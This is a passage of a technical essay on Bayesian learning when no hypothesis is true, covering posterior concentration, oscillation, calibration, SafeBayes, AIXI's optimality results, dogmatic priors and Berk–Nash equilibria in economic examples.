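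These networks had at most four layers, but training had to trace the effect of each change through ten future steps, which made them behave like networks of about forty layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. The results are therefore mainly evidence about training methods, but they also illustrate well how an embedded agent can keep changing what its own predictor has to predict, even when its world contains nothing else.

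### Omission by accident and by necessity

A prior over a fair coin and a coin with a bias of 0.7 omits a coin with a bias of 0.6 only because nobody included it. Adding it as a third hypothesis solves the problem, since changing the learner doesn't change the coin. Ordinary reinforcement learning is similar in principle. As Lewandowski and colleagues point out, the environment usually has a limited capacity, and designers can always enlarge the agent until its capacity exceeds the environment's. A storm is an intermediate case because predicting it takes a lot of computation. An agent with too little computing power has to leave the storm out of its model, but a large enough agent outside the storm doesn't.

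In the road example, a better mapmaker faces a different road. Similarly, when an adversary responds to the learner's probabilities, adding a hypothesis changes the learner's mixture and therefore the sequence it must predict. In such a world, any pool of hypotheses that yields a computable mixture must omit the truth, however large the pool is.

The observations alone may not reveal which kind of omission has occurred. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails could come from a machine that alternates regardless of what the learner predicts, or from an adversary working against Laplace's rule. Both give the learner the same data and losses. They differ only once the designer adds the alternating pattern to the prior. The machine still alternates, and the learner soon predicts it almost perfectly, but the adversary now starts with tails because the new prior favors heads.

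An agent can be embedded without being in the adversary's world, or even in one where its observations take much computation to predict. Suppose an agent sits in a remote region of the Game of Life where no live cell ever reaches its input cells. It is a tiny part of an infinite world that can carry out any computation. But it will only ever observe blank cells, so "the cells will always be blank" is a true and complete hypothesis about its observations, and evaluating it takes almost no computation.

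## What the posterior does when every hypothesis is wrong

A learner whose hypotheses are all false can still apply Bayes' rule, and the relative bound keeps its log loss close to that of its best hypothesis. But people who use Bayesian methods usually also want to know what the posterior settles on and whether its probabilities and estimates can be trusted. These questions are easiest to answer for a learner that only predicts, since a learner that acts also influences which data it sees.

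### Where the posterior settles

Suppose the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, like flips of a single coin. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior then concentrates on a fixed set of hypotheses, even if none of them is true. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, if there are finitely many hypotheses, this set contains those with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution.

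The reason is the law of large numbers. Each observation x multiplies the odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B by A(x)/B(x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the average term in that sum is the difference between the two divergences. After n observations, ignoring the prior odds,

log odds of A against B ≈ n · (D(B) − D(A))

where D(A) is the KL divergence of A from the truth. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the closer hypothesis.

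Suppose a coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, a coin with a 4/5 chance and a fair coin. The divergences are 0.070 bits for the 4/5 coin and 0.082 for the fair coin, so the learner eventually becomes certain of the 4/5 coin. This can take a long time, because random fluctuations can hide such a small difference. After 1,000 flips, the fair coin still fits the data better about a third of the time, and after 10,000 flips, about one time in nine.

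Near-certainty also doesn't mean that the favoured hypothesis fits the evidence. The same lecture notes describe a learner who is wrong about how its evidence arises. Say it considers two coins, with chances of heads of 0.6 and 0.4, but the actual coin has two heads. After 100 flips, the odds are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of the 0.6 coin, although the observed sequence had a probability of less than 10⁻²² under that hypothesis. The learner still puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 0.6. Its posterior compares the hypotheses only with each other, so it can't show that both fit the evidence badly.

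If every hypothesis gives probability zero to something that then happens, there is no posterior, because Bayes' rule divides by zero. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016), which extends Berk's approach to agents who act, excludes such cases by assumption. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's approach to pools of hypotheses that a finite list of parameters can't describe. Its results require conditions on the size of the pool and on how much prior weight lies near the closest hypotheses.

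Berk's theorem still allows many problems. MIRI lists five things that can go wrong without realizability: the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may be uncalibrated, and estimates of hidden variables, causal structure, and statistics such as the mean may all be arbitrarily bad.

### Oscillation

Berk pointed out that the set on which the posterior concentrates may contain several hypotheses, and that the posterior need not converge within it. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads and a coin with a 3/4 chance, and the true coin is fair. Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 3/4 coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 100 flips the difference is typically around 10, in which case the learner gives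 odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of one of the two coins.

The difference between the number of heads and tails is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often, so the odds never stop reversing. The reversals are unevenly spaced. Over 10,000 flips, the odds return to even about 80 times on average. Yet in half of such sequences they don't return at all during the last 5,000 flips, and someone who watched only those flips would think that the learner had settled on one hypothesis.

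The learner's log loss always stays within one bit of the better coin's, as the relative bound requires. But each coin's loss averages 0.21 bits per flip more than the true coin's, so over 10,000 flips the learner loses about 2,000 bits more than someone who knows that the coin is fair. The learner's forecast was exactly right before the first flip, when both weights were one half, and it would have stayed right if the learner had ignored all the data.

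An exact tie is a special case, but a near-tie behaves the same way for a long time. If the true coin has a 0.51 chance of heads, the posterior will eventually settle on the 3/4 coin, but after 1,000 flips the 1/4 coin still has about a one-in-four chance of being ahead.

The posterior can oscillate even without a tie if the data are not independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a sequence consists of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before, and the learner uses Laplace's rule. At the end of each run, about two thirds of all flips have landed on the side that just finished its run. The learner therefore gives that side a probability of about 2/3, but it doesn't come up at all in the next run. The learner still gives it a probability above one half for the first third of that run, and by the end gives about 2/3 to the other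 side.

The swings never shrink, but the learner's confidence grows. After about a million flips, its posterior for the coin's bias is a narrow peak with a standard deviation of 0.0005. A million flips later the peak is even narrower and sits about 0.33 away. Over the first 1,048,575 flips, which make up exactly 20 runs, the learner loses about 963,000 bits, hardly better than guessing. No coin of fixed bias does appreciably better, so the relative bound holds. A child would notice the pattern. (Beliefs about mathematics can swing in a similar way as proofs accumulate, for related reasons.)

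### Letting the best hypothesis change

The trouble in the doubling runs is that the best hypothesis keeps changing, and a Bayes mixture of fixed coins gives no probability to such changes. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's "Tracking the Best Expert" (1998) proposed a remedy. After each Bayesian update, their forecaster moves a small fraction α of every hypothesis's weight to the other hypotheses. With two hypotheses, neither weight can then fall below α, so a hypothesis that has done badly for a million steps can recover within a few.

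If the only hypotheses were "always heads" and "always tails", ordinary updating would fail at the second flip, which refutes whichever hypothesis survived the first. A forecaster that uses sharing with α = 1/1000 gives the new side a probability of 1/1000 when a run ends, so it loses about 10 bits on that flip, but by the next flip it is almost certain of the right answer. It loses about 0.0014 bits on each remaining flip. Over the same 20 runs it loses about 1,700 bits, while Laplace's rule loses 963,000.

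The method is still Bayesian in the sense that it gives the same forecasts as a Bayes mixture whose hypotheses are *sequences* of the original ones, such as "heads for one flip, then tails for two, then heads". A sequence that switches often has a low prior weight, so the relative bound is looser for it. The forecaster does nearly as well as the best sequence with few switches, whatever the data.

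Sharing helps less with the two coins when the true coin is fair. With α = 1/1000 the odds can never exceed 999 to 1, so a surplus of six or seven flips the other way is enough to reverse them. The learner recovers faster from each mistake, but its forecasts still swing between 1/4 and 3/4. They would stay at one half only if sharing were heavy enough to erase the evidence after every flip. If one of the original hypotheses is true and stays true, sharing also prevents the forecaster from ever becoming certain of it, and the forecaster can lose up to 0.0014 bits per flip indefinitely.

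### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, events they give a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a Bayesian who learns each outcome before making the next forecast expects to be well calibrated. This expectation is relative to the Bayesian's own probabilities, and so is the guarantee that posterior weights converge with probability one.

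Over 10,000 flips of the fair coin, more than nine in ten of the two-coin learner's forecasts are within 0.01 of either 1/4 or 3/4, but heads comes up half the time in both groups. The learner's prior assigns a tiny probability to such a mismatch over 10,000 flips, and zero probability to one that goes on forever. Updating can't correct the mismatch, because it only moves weight between the two coins.

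Dawid considered his theorem destructive to the view that a forecaster need only be coherent, that is, obey the rules of probability. He wrote that if an event that matters happens after a distribution gave it zero probability, one should treat the distribution with suspicion and modify or replace it. This is sensible advice, but a forecaster can't follow it by conditioning on evidence.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no prior gives calibrated forecasts in every possible world. Its short construction uses weather that depends on the forecaster, like Putnam's adversarial sequence and the builders who disprove the map. If the forecast chance of rain is one half or less, the real chance is the forecast plus one half. If the forecast is more than one half, the real chance is one minus the forecast. Rain then falls on 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of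 30 per cent, and on 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 70 per cent. No forecast matches the frequency of rain on the days it is given.

The construction works only if the weather can depend on the exact forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses each forecast at random can be calibrated, as closely as desired, against any weather, provided each day's weather doesn't depend on the outcome of that day's random choice. One proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature, which sets the chance of rain. If the forecaster knew that chance in advance, they could announce it, rounded to a nearby percentage, and the record would stay calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, some random choice of forecast does as well on average without that knowledge.

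Calibration, unlike convergence to the truth, doesn't require realizability or even a prior. It is also weaker than it sounds. A forecaster who gives heads a 50 per cent chance on every flip of the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about the next flip.

### Means, hidden variables and causes

A statistician wants to know the mean of some quantity and models the quantity with a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak in the middle. The real data are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Their median is 1 and the standard deviation of their logarithms is 3, so the true mean is e⁴·⁵, or about 90.

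The log loss of a Laplace distribution depends on the distance between each observation and the centre, and the median is the centre with the smallest expected distance. The closest hypothesis is therefore centred at the true median, 1. Because the distribution is symmetric, its mean is also 1, so the posterior converges on a mean of 1 when the true mean is about 90. More data only makes the statistician more confident in the wrong estimate. If the standard deviation of the logarithms were 5, the true mean would be about 268,000 and the estimate would still be 1, which is why MIRI can call such errors arbitrarily large.

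A latent variable is a quantity in the model that the learner never observes directly. Suppose a hundred thermometers hang in the same sunny window, and the latent variable is the air temperature. The sun adds the same error to every reading, typically about one degree, and each thermometer also has an independent error of about one degree. The learner's model includes only the independent errors. It averages the readings and concludes that it knows the air temperature to within about 0.1 degrees, but its estimate is typically off by about one degree. Yet it predicts the reading of another thermometer in the window well, because the sun heats that one too.

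A learner can get causal structure wrong in a similar way when its hypotheses leave out a common cause. Suppose a hidden fair coin sets two lights, and each light independently matches the coin 90 per cent of the time. The lights then agree 82 per cent of the time. A learner considers three hypotheses: the first light controls the second, the second controls the first, or the two are unrelated. After a hundred observations, the odds against the third hypothesis are typically billions to one. The learner divides its belief between the other two, which are also false. Each wrongly implies that switching one of the lights by hand would change the other.

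In these last two examples, one of the learner's hypotheses gives the observations exactly the right probabilities, so the merging theorem applies and the learner's predictions converge to the truth. But its account of things it doesn't observe is false, and more data of the same kind won't correct that.

### A regression that gets worse with more accurate data

The examples so far are small enough to work out by hand. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar trouble in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics, which predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of inputs plus noise. Their pool contained models that used none of the inputs, only the first, the first two, and so on up to the first 50. All assumed normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere. The priors were standard and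 favoured models with fewer inputs.

In one set of experiments, the model was correct. Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/40, and the other 46 inputs were irrelevant. In the other set, each data point had a 50% chance of having all inputs and Y exactly zero. Otherwise, it came from the same formula, but with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance was still 1/40, so the model's only false assumption was that the noise was equally strong everywhere.

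The pool still contained a good hypothesis, with the right four weights and a variance of 1/40. It had the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest squared error, and its variance matched its average squared error. The points at zero lay exactly on its line, so one would expect them to do no harm.

Averaged over 30 runs, the Bayesian learner did very well when the model was correct. When it was not, the posterior favoured models with many irrelevant inputs. Up to about 100 observations, the learner's squared error, averaged over time, was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The learner was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made. It then recovered, but more slowly with 100 inputs available than with 50, although the extra inputs had made no difference when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with an unlimited number of inputs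 the learner would never recover. They have no proof of this for regression, but Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

The effect is easy to see in curve fitting. The true curve is a flat line at zero, the pool contains polynomials of degree up to 50, and about half of 100 data points lie exactly at the origin. The learner's average curve swings well away from the line. The same learner finds the line if we delete the points at the origin, which have no noise.

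Grünwald and van Ommen tried many variations. Changing the distribution of the inputs gave the same result, and placing points near zero instead of exactly at zero gave a milder version of it. One commonly recommended prior worked well until they raised the share of zero points, and then it failed too. Several non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often something similar happens with real data.

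### Why low log loss didn't help

The relative bound seems to forbid all this. For a single hypothesis with variance σ², with logarithms to base e,

expected log loss = (squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

so a hypothesis whose log loss is close to the lowest in the pool also has a squared error close to the lowest. The mixture's total log loss can exceed that of the best hypothesis only by a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. One would therefore expect its squared error to be nearly as good.

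The explanation is that the formula holds for single hypotheses, but the mixture is an average of many and may resemble none of them. In the experiments, the mixture gave very narrow predictions for points at zero, which greatly reduced its log loss there. Elsewhere its predictions had the wrong centre, but this raised its log loss by less than the narrow predictions had lowered it. Its total log loss was therefore lower than that of the hypothesis closest to the truth, although its squared error was higher.

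In one run, the mixture led that hypothesis by more than 30 nats of log loss (about 43 bits) after about 90 observations. If a hypothesis ν is true, the expected value of ξ(x)/ν(x) is at most one, so the mixture beats ν by K bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᴷ. For 43 bits, this bound is about one in ten trillion, so a Bayesian should find the result astonishing. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

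The two coins are a simple example of this. When they are weighted equally, their mixture gives heads a probability of one half, which is correct but differs from both coins. If the pool contained every mixture of its members, every mixture would match some hypothesis in the pool, and Grünwald and van Ommen argue that this bad kind of misspecification could not occur. In the coin example, it is enough to add every coin whose probability of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4. In the regression, the pool would have to include noise distributions made from any number of bell curves, which is impractical.

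A larger pool of hypotheses makes the problem worse, because false hypotheses separate slowly. Suppose one hypothesis gives a coin a 1/4 chance of heads and the other gives it 3/4. If the true chance is 3/4, the 1/4 hypothesis is ahead after 50 flips about four times in 100,000. If the true chance is 0.6, so that both hypotheses are false, the 1/4 hypothesis is ahead about six times in 100. With only two hypotheses, the worse one eventually falls behind. In a large pool, many bad hypotheses each have such a chance of being ahead, so at any given time some of them probably are.

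### SafeBayes

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior weight:

new weight of ν ∝ w(ν) · ν(x)^η

With η = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights don't change. With η = ½, a hundred observations move the weights as far as fifty would under Bayes' rule. Several people had suggested such a formula before. Choosing η is hard because the best value depends on the unknown truth.

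In the experiments, the usual Bayesian method of choosing the η with the lowest log loss selected values close to 1, because hypercompression makes that loss look good. The Safe Bayesian algorithm (SafeBayes) instead averages the hypotheses' separate losses at every step, weighted by the posterior. This average is the expected loss of a forecaster who draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and predicts with it alone. SafeBayes adds up these averages over the data and picks the η with the smallest total. Such a forecaster can't benefit from a mixture that predicts better than all its parts, so a low total means that the posterior favours hypotheses that are good individually.

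In the main experiment with the wrong model, SafeBayes usually picked an η of about 0.4. It found the right four inputs quickly, and adding irrelevant inputs hardly affected it. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as it did with the correct model, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. With the correct model, it did slightly worse than Bayes' rule in the main experiment. It did better than Bayes' rule in a variant that always used all 50 inputs, because the true weights were much smaller than expected under the prior.

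The difference between the two kinds of loss is also a warning sign. When the two coins are at even odds, a randomly drawn coin loses 1.21 bits on average and the mixture loses 1 bit. Over 10,000 flips of a fair coin, these differences total about 60 bits. If one of the two coins had produced the flips, the total would be about 1 bit, however long the sequence. Grünwald and van Ommen prove, for countable pools that meet some further conditions, that a Bayesian expects the total to grow very slowly, so a large total is evidence that the model is wrong.

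The proof that SafeBayes finds the closest hypothesis requires a ceiling on how much any two hypotheses can differ in the probability they give to an outcome, and the regression models have no such ceiling. The proof also concerns an average of all the posteriors so far, which is not how a Bayesian normally predicts. Of the four variants that Grünwald and van Ommen tested, one was not competitive and none of the others was clearly best. They recommend ordinary Bayesian prediction for anyone who cares only about log loss. Slower learning also only helps the learner find the best hypothesis it already has. In the example with two coins and a fair truth, neither coin is better than the other. A randomly drawn coin loses 1.21 bits a flip on average whatever the weights are, so on average the SafeBayes criterion doesn't favor any learning rate.

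### When a wrong model is harmless

People often get good results from models they know to be false. Grünwald and van Ommen mention language models that assume each word depends only on the previous three, and they say that every successful data compression method they know of rests on an obviously wrong model. Compression is the clearest case, because the goal is low log loss and the relative bound holds even if no hypothesis is true. The pool only has to contain a hypothesis that compresses well.

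For other goals, a wrong model is harmless if the closest hypothesis gives the right answer to the question at hand and the posterior reaches it. The statistician who modelled log-normal data with a Laplace distribution could have used a normal distribution, which also fits those data badly. But under a normal distribution the log loss depends on squared distance, and the centre with the smallest expected squared distance is the mean. The estimate would therefore have approached 90, though slowly, because the data vary so much that even a million observations would leave an error of about 8. Both models get the shape of the data wrong, but the closest normal distribution has the right average. Choosing a model on that basis requires knowing in advance which question it will be used to answer.

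A pool can also be wrong by too little to matter. Suppose the true coin has a 0.6 chance of heads and the learner considers only 0.59 and 0.61. The posterior may still shift between them for a very long time, and it may be close to certain of whichever is ahead. But its forecasts always stay within 0.01 of the truth, and its average excess loss is at most about 0.0003 bits a flip. The coins of 1/4 and 3/4 led to large errors because they were far from the fair coin and from each other. Whether a learner can fill its pool densely enough to avoid such gaps depends on how many hypotheses it can handle and how much it knows about the process beforehand. Fifty evenly spaced biases are enough for a single coin, but no number of them is enough for the doubling runs, because no fixed bias predicts that sequence well.

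## Acting on a model that leaves out the truth

When an agent acts on its beliefs, its actions determine which data it receives, and those data shape its next beliefs. Coin flips, by contrast, don't depend on what anyone believes about the coin.

Suppose a commuter can drive through a tunnel or over a bridge. She correctly believes that the tunnel takes 30 minutes, but she thinks the bridge takes 40 when it takes only 20. She takes the tunnel every morning, so her forecast is always correct. Her observations never change the relative weights of hypotheses that disagree only about the bridge. After ten years, her log loss is close to the minimum, but she still wastes ten minutes a day.

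This is compatible with all the convergence theorems, since they concern what she will observe given what she does. Leike states the general version for agents that collect rewards. If the true environment is among its hypotheses, a Bayesian agent eventually learns how much reward its own policy (its complete rule for choosing actions) brings, but it may never learn how much reward other policies would bring.

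### What is known about AIXI's actions

AIXI maximises expected reward under its prior, so no other policy earns more on average when environments are weighted by that prior. This is true by definition, whatever the real environment is, and it is only as informative as the prior.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike shows that this is trivial, because every policy, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal if the class of environments contains all computable ones. If two policies differ, at some point they choose different actions, and some computable environment gives the maximum reward forever after the first policy's choice and no reward after any other. The first policy does better there, so the second can't be at least as good in every environment.

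Asymptotic optimality is more demanding, because it requires the agent's expected future reward to approach what the best policy for the true environment could still earn from the same position. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI doesn't achieve this, even though the true environment is in its prior. In his counterexample, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and from some time on the agent's expected future reward stays one half below the best available. Orseau attributes this to the "good enough" effect, in which the agent at some point concludes that its present strategy is good enough and that further exploration would lose more reward than it is likely to gain.

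Exploring once at the start isn't sufficient either. In a simplified version of an example from Leike's thesis, an agent can collect a small reward at every step or walk down a long corridor that gives no reward along the way. The possible environments differ in when a large reward becomes available at the far end, which may be at any time step or never. A walk that finds nothing shows only that the reward hasn't become available so far. To be asymptotically optimal in all these environments, the agent has to keep walking the whole corridor from time to time, forever.

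Thompson sampling makes an agent do this. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In Leike's version, it follows each policy for long enough to cover nearly all of its discounted future reward, and this period gets longer as the agent gets older. If the posterior gives 1 per cent to environments in which the corridor is worth walking, the agent walks it after about one draw in a hundred. AIXI would average over all the environments and might never walk it.

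Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal if the true environment is in the prior. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and it doesn't rule out irreversible mistakes. An agent that falls into a trap it can't escape counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. To show that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero, Leike has to assume that the environment always allows recovery.

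### Priors that rule out exploration

Realizability is therefore not enough to make AIXI act well in the long run. In 2015, Leike and Hutter published a construction, the dogmatic prior, that shows how badly AIXI can act. It can be built for any computable policy, however foolish. For the policy of doing nothing, one such prior contains every environment in AIXI's usual prior, plus a copy of each that behaves identically while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. The copies get 99 per cent of the weight and the originals 1 per cent.

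An agent with this prior believes that any action has a 99 per cent chance of leading to zero reward forever and a 1 per cent chance of leading to a reward of at most 1, so it expects at most 0.01 from acting. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it does nothing. Evidence can't correct the 99 per cent, because each original and its copy make the same predictions until the agent acts. If the agent comes to expect 0.01 or less from doing nothing, the argument no longer applies and it may act.

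The prior still satisfies the assumptions of the prediction theorems. Every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its former weight, which loosens the relative bound on log loss by at most about 6.6 bits. The agent doesn't lose even that much, because while idle it makes exactly the same forecasts as under the usual prior. Choosing a different universal machine can produce a prior like this. That choice changes only a constant in a predictor's loss bound, but it can determine everything an agent does.

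This also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. Leike shows that with some choice of prior, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum, and that an AIXI agent with a bad prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior.

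A Thompson sampler with the dogmatic prior would eventually draw one of the original environments, act on it, and find out whether the threat was real. This helps if the threat is false, but if it is true, the agent loses all future reward.

### Beliefs that fit the data they produce

Economists have worked out in more detail what happens to agents whose hypotheses are all false. They have studied such agents since at least the 1970s, when they modeled firms that estimate demand while ignoring their competitors' prices. Berk's theorem identifies which hypotheses an agent of this kind ends up with if its data come from a fixed source. When the agent acts, the source depends on its actions, so Esponda and Pouzo weight each action by how often the agent takes it.

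Let σ(x) be the share of the time that the agent takes action x. Let Q(x) be the true distribution of consequences after x, and Q_θ(x) the distribution according to hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ is

K(σ, θ) = sum over all x of σ(x) · D(Q(x), Q_θ(x))

where D is the KL divergence of the hypothesis from the truth. A hypothesis pays for its errors about an action in proportion to how often the agent takes that action. Errors about actions that the agent never takes cost nothing.

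The shares σ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief over the hypotheses meets two conditions. The belief gives positive weight only to hypotheses with the smallest misfit K(σ, θ), and every action the agent takes has the highest expected payoff under that belief. The commuter is in such an equilibrium because she always takes the tunnel, her hypothesis fits the tunnel perfectly, and the tunnel is the best choice under that hypothesis. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, players must have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions. Esponda and Pouzo's definition also covers several players, whose data then depend on each other's strategies.

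They prove that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and consequences and the hypotheses meet some mild conditions. They also prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. Some equilibria may be unreachable from any reasonable prior, but learners who make mistakes at a rate that falls to zero over time can end up at any of them.

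### A monopolist who keeps changing its price

In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko published an example of a Bayesian seller who learns about demand from a false model and never settles on a price. Esponda and Pouzo solve a case of this kind in which a monopolist can charge either 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, with random variation of about one unit either way. It has no costs, so its average profit is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, and it should always charge 2.

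The monopolist correctly believes that average sales follow a straight line, a − b × price. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, but the monopolist considers only values of a between 33 and 40 and of b between 3 and 3.5, so the true line is not among its hypotheses.

Suppose the monopolist charges 2 for a long time and sells 34 units. It comes to believe the only one of its hypotheses that predicts those sales, the line with a = 40 and b = 3. On this line, it would sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100, so it raises the price to 10. It actually sells 2 units and earns 20. If it kept charging 10, it would come to believe lines that predict sales of 2 at that price. Those lines also predict sales of about 27 to 30 at a price of 2, which would earn at least 53, so it would return to 2. The monopolist cannot stay at either price, because the sales it sees there eventually lead it to prefer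 the other.

The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The best-fitting line then has a = 40 and b = 10/3. It predicts sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high price, so both prices seem to earn 66.7. Both sales forecasts are wrong, but the monopolist's actual average revenue is also 66.7, since it earns 68 in 35 periods and 20 in one. The false model costs it about 1.3 per period compared with always charging 2.

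The monopolist can mix the two prices without deliberately randomizing. After 350 periods at the low price, it takes roughly ten periods at the high price for its estimate of b to rise to 10/3, and it then switches back. From then on, each period at the high price is followed by about 35 at the low price, and this cycle continues indefinitely.

### Praise, criticism and taxes

A wrong model can also lead an agent to credit its own actions with effects they don't have. Esponda and Pouzo formalise a story from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about an instructor who praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the instructor's comments have no effect. But a very good performance is usually followed by a worse one, and a very bad performance by a better one. The instructor doesn't allow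 for this and attributes the changes to praise and criticism.

The instructor dislikes lying. Suppose the penalty for praising a below-average performance, or criticising an above-average one, is 1.8 times the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium the instructor then criticises every performance less than about one standard deviation above average, which is 84 per cent of them. The evidence seems to justify this, because performances improve by 0.29 standard deviations on average after criticism and fall by 1.5 after praise.

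The same instructor could learn the truth without a better model by tossing a coin to decide between praise and criticism. Both groups would then contain the same mix of good and bad performances, and the average change in each would be zero, so the best-fitting hypothesis would be that neither praise nor criticism has any effect. The model would still be wrong about how one performance relates to the next, but this error would no longer distort the comparison the instructor uses to choose between them.

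Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples compares two false models of income tax. Suppose the tax on an income of z is 0.1z², income equals effort plus some bell-shaped noise, and an effort of x is as bad for the person as losing x²/2 of income. The best effort is 0.83. A person who confuses the average tax rate with the rate on the next unit of income underestimates the tax on extra income, and settles at 0.91. Another person believes that the tax schedule is a straight line with some fixed starting amount. This is also false, but the line that best fits their data has the correct slope at the effort they choose, so they settle at 0.83. They would be badly wrong about the tax on a much larger income, but this doesn't matter unless they have reason to consider earning one.

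### Frequencies that converge when actions do not

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, track how often agents like the monopolist have taken each action. They prove that the posterior eventually concentrates on hypotheses whose misfit, given the frequencies so far, is close to the smallest possible, whether or not the frequencies settle. Past frequencies therefore approximately determine beliefs, and beliefs determine the next action. After t steps, one more action changes the frequencies by at most about 1/t, so their path becomes smoother over time. The researchers approximate this path by a curve that follows a generalised differential equation, and study the curve's long-run behaviour.

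In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly bets on whether some event will happen. The event happens with probability 3/4 when the agent bets against it and 1/4 when the agent bets on it, but the agent believes the probability is fixed and doesn't depend on its bets. Whenever the agent has mostly bet against the event, the event has happened more than half the time, so the agent starts betting on it, and the reverse happens when it has mostly bet on the event. The agent therefore never settles on one bet, though in the long run it makes each bet half the time.

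The agent's estimate of the probability converges to one half, which is how often the event happens. It therefore expects to win half its bets, but it wins only a quarter of them. The false model doesn't reduce the agent's wins here, since either bet wins a quarter of the time however often the agent makes it. The event reacts to the agent's bets much as the builders reacted to the map, although less reliably.

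Frequencies don't always converge. The researchers also describe an agent with three actions that again ignores its own influence on what it observes. When it has mostly taken the first action, it prefers the second. Mostly taking the second leads it to prefer the third, and mostly taking the third leads it back to the first. Taking each action a third of the time is an equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows, and the frequencies cycle forever. As actions accumulate, each new one changes the frequencies less, so each cycle takes longer than the one before, as in the sequence of heads and tails whose runs keep doubling.

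### An overconfident agent

The monopolist's mistakes at least push it back towards the better price, but in other cases an agent's mistakes reinforce each other. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack (2018) studied an agent that overestimates its own ability while learning about a feature of the world that determines which action is best. Overconfidence distorts what the agent learns about that feature. They proved that the learning converges in their model.

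A numerical example shows how this can make choices worse with experience. A manager's profit equals her skill plus the market's strength, minus a tenth of the squared difference between her budget and the market's strength, plus noise that averages zero. Her skill and the market's strength are both 10, so the best budget is 10, which yields an average profit of 20. But she is certain that her skill is 11.6.

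She starts with the right idea of the market and sets the right budget. She expects a profit of 21.6 and gets 20. As she never doubts her skill, she blames the market, and the strength that best explains her results is 8.6. She cuts her budget to 8.6. Profit falls to 19.8, which is again less than she expected, and she lowers her estimate to 8.2. She cuts the budget again, and profit falls to 19.7. This continues until both her estimate and her budget reach 8, where profit averages 19.6. (These steps assume that she considers only the results under her latest budget. If she used all her data, she would approach the same point more slowly.)

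If she had kept the budget at 10, her estimate would have stayed at 8.6 and her profit at 20. Acting on what she learned increased her error about the market from 1.4 to 2, even though her forecasts improved throughout. Her first forecast was 1.6 too high, and at the end she expects 11.6 + 8 = 19.6, which is exactly what she gets.

### When learning converges

No general theorem guarantees that an agent with a false model will settle down, and the known results depend on the structure of the problem. Esponda and colleagues prove one such result for agents whose hypotheses differ in a single number between 0 and 1. The agent's belief converges with probability one if every mix of actions has exactly one best-fitting hypothesis, only finitely many hypotheses are possible equilibrium beliefs, and a technical condition holds. Having a single number helps because an estimate that can only go up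 or down cannot go round in a circle. The agent's actions may still alternate forever, as the bets do.

The agent's eventual belief can depend on luck. In another of their examples, the agent estimates an average that is 1 if it takes one action and 0 if it takes the other, but it thinks its actions don't affect the average. It prefers the first action only while its estimate is between 1/3 and 2/3. An estimate in that range rises towards 2/3, and one below 1/3 falls towards 0. Beliefs at 2/3 and 0 are both stable, so two agents with the same model and preferences can end up with different beliefs because their early observations differed.

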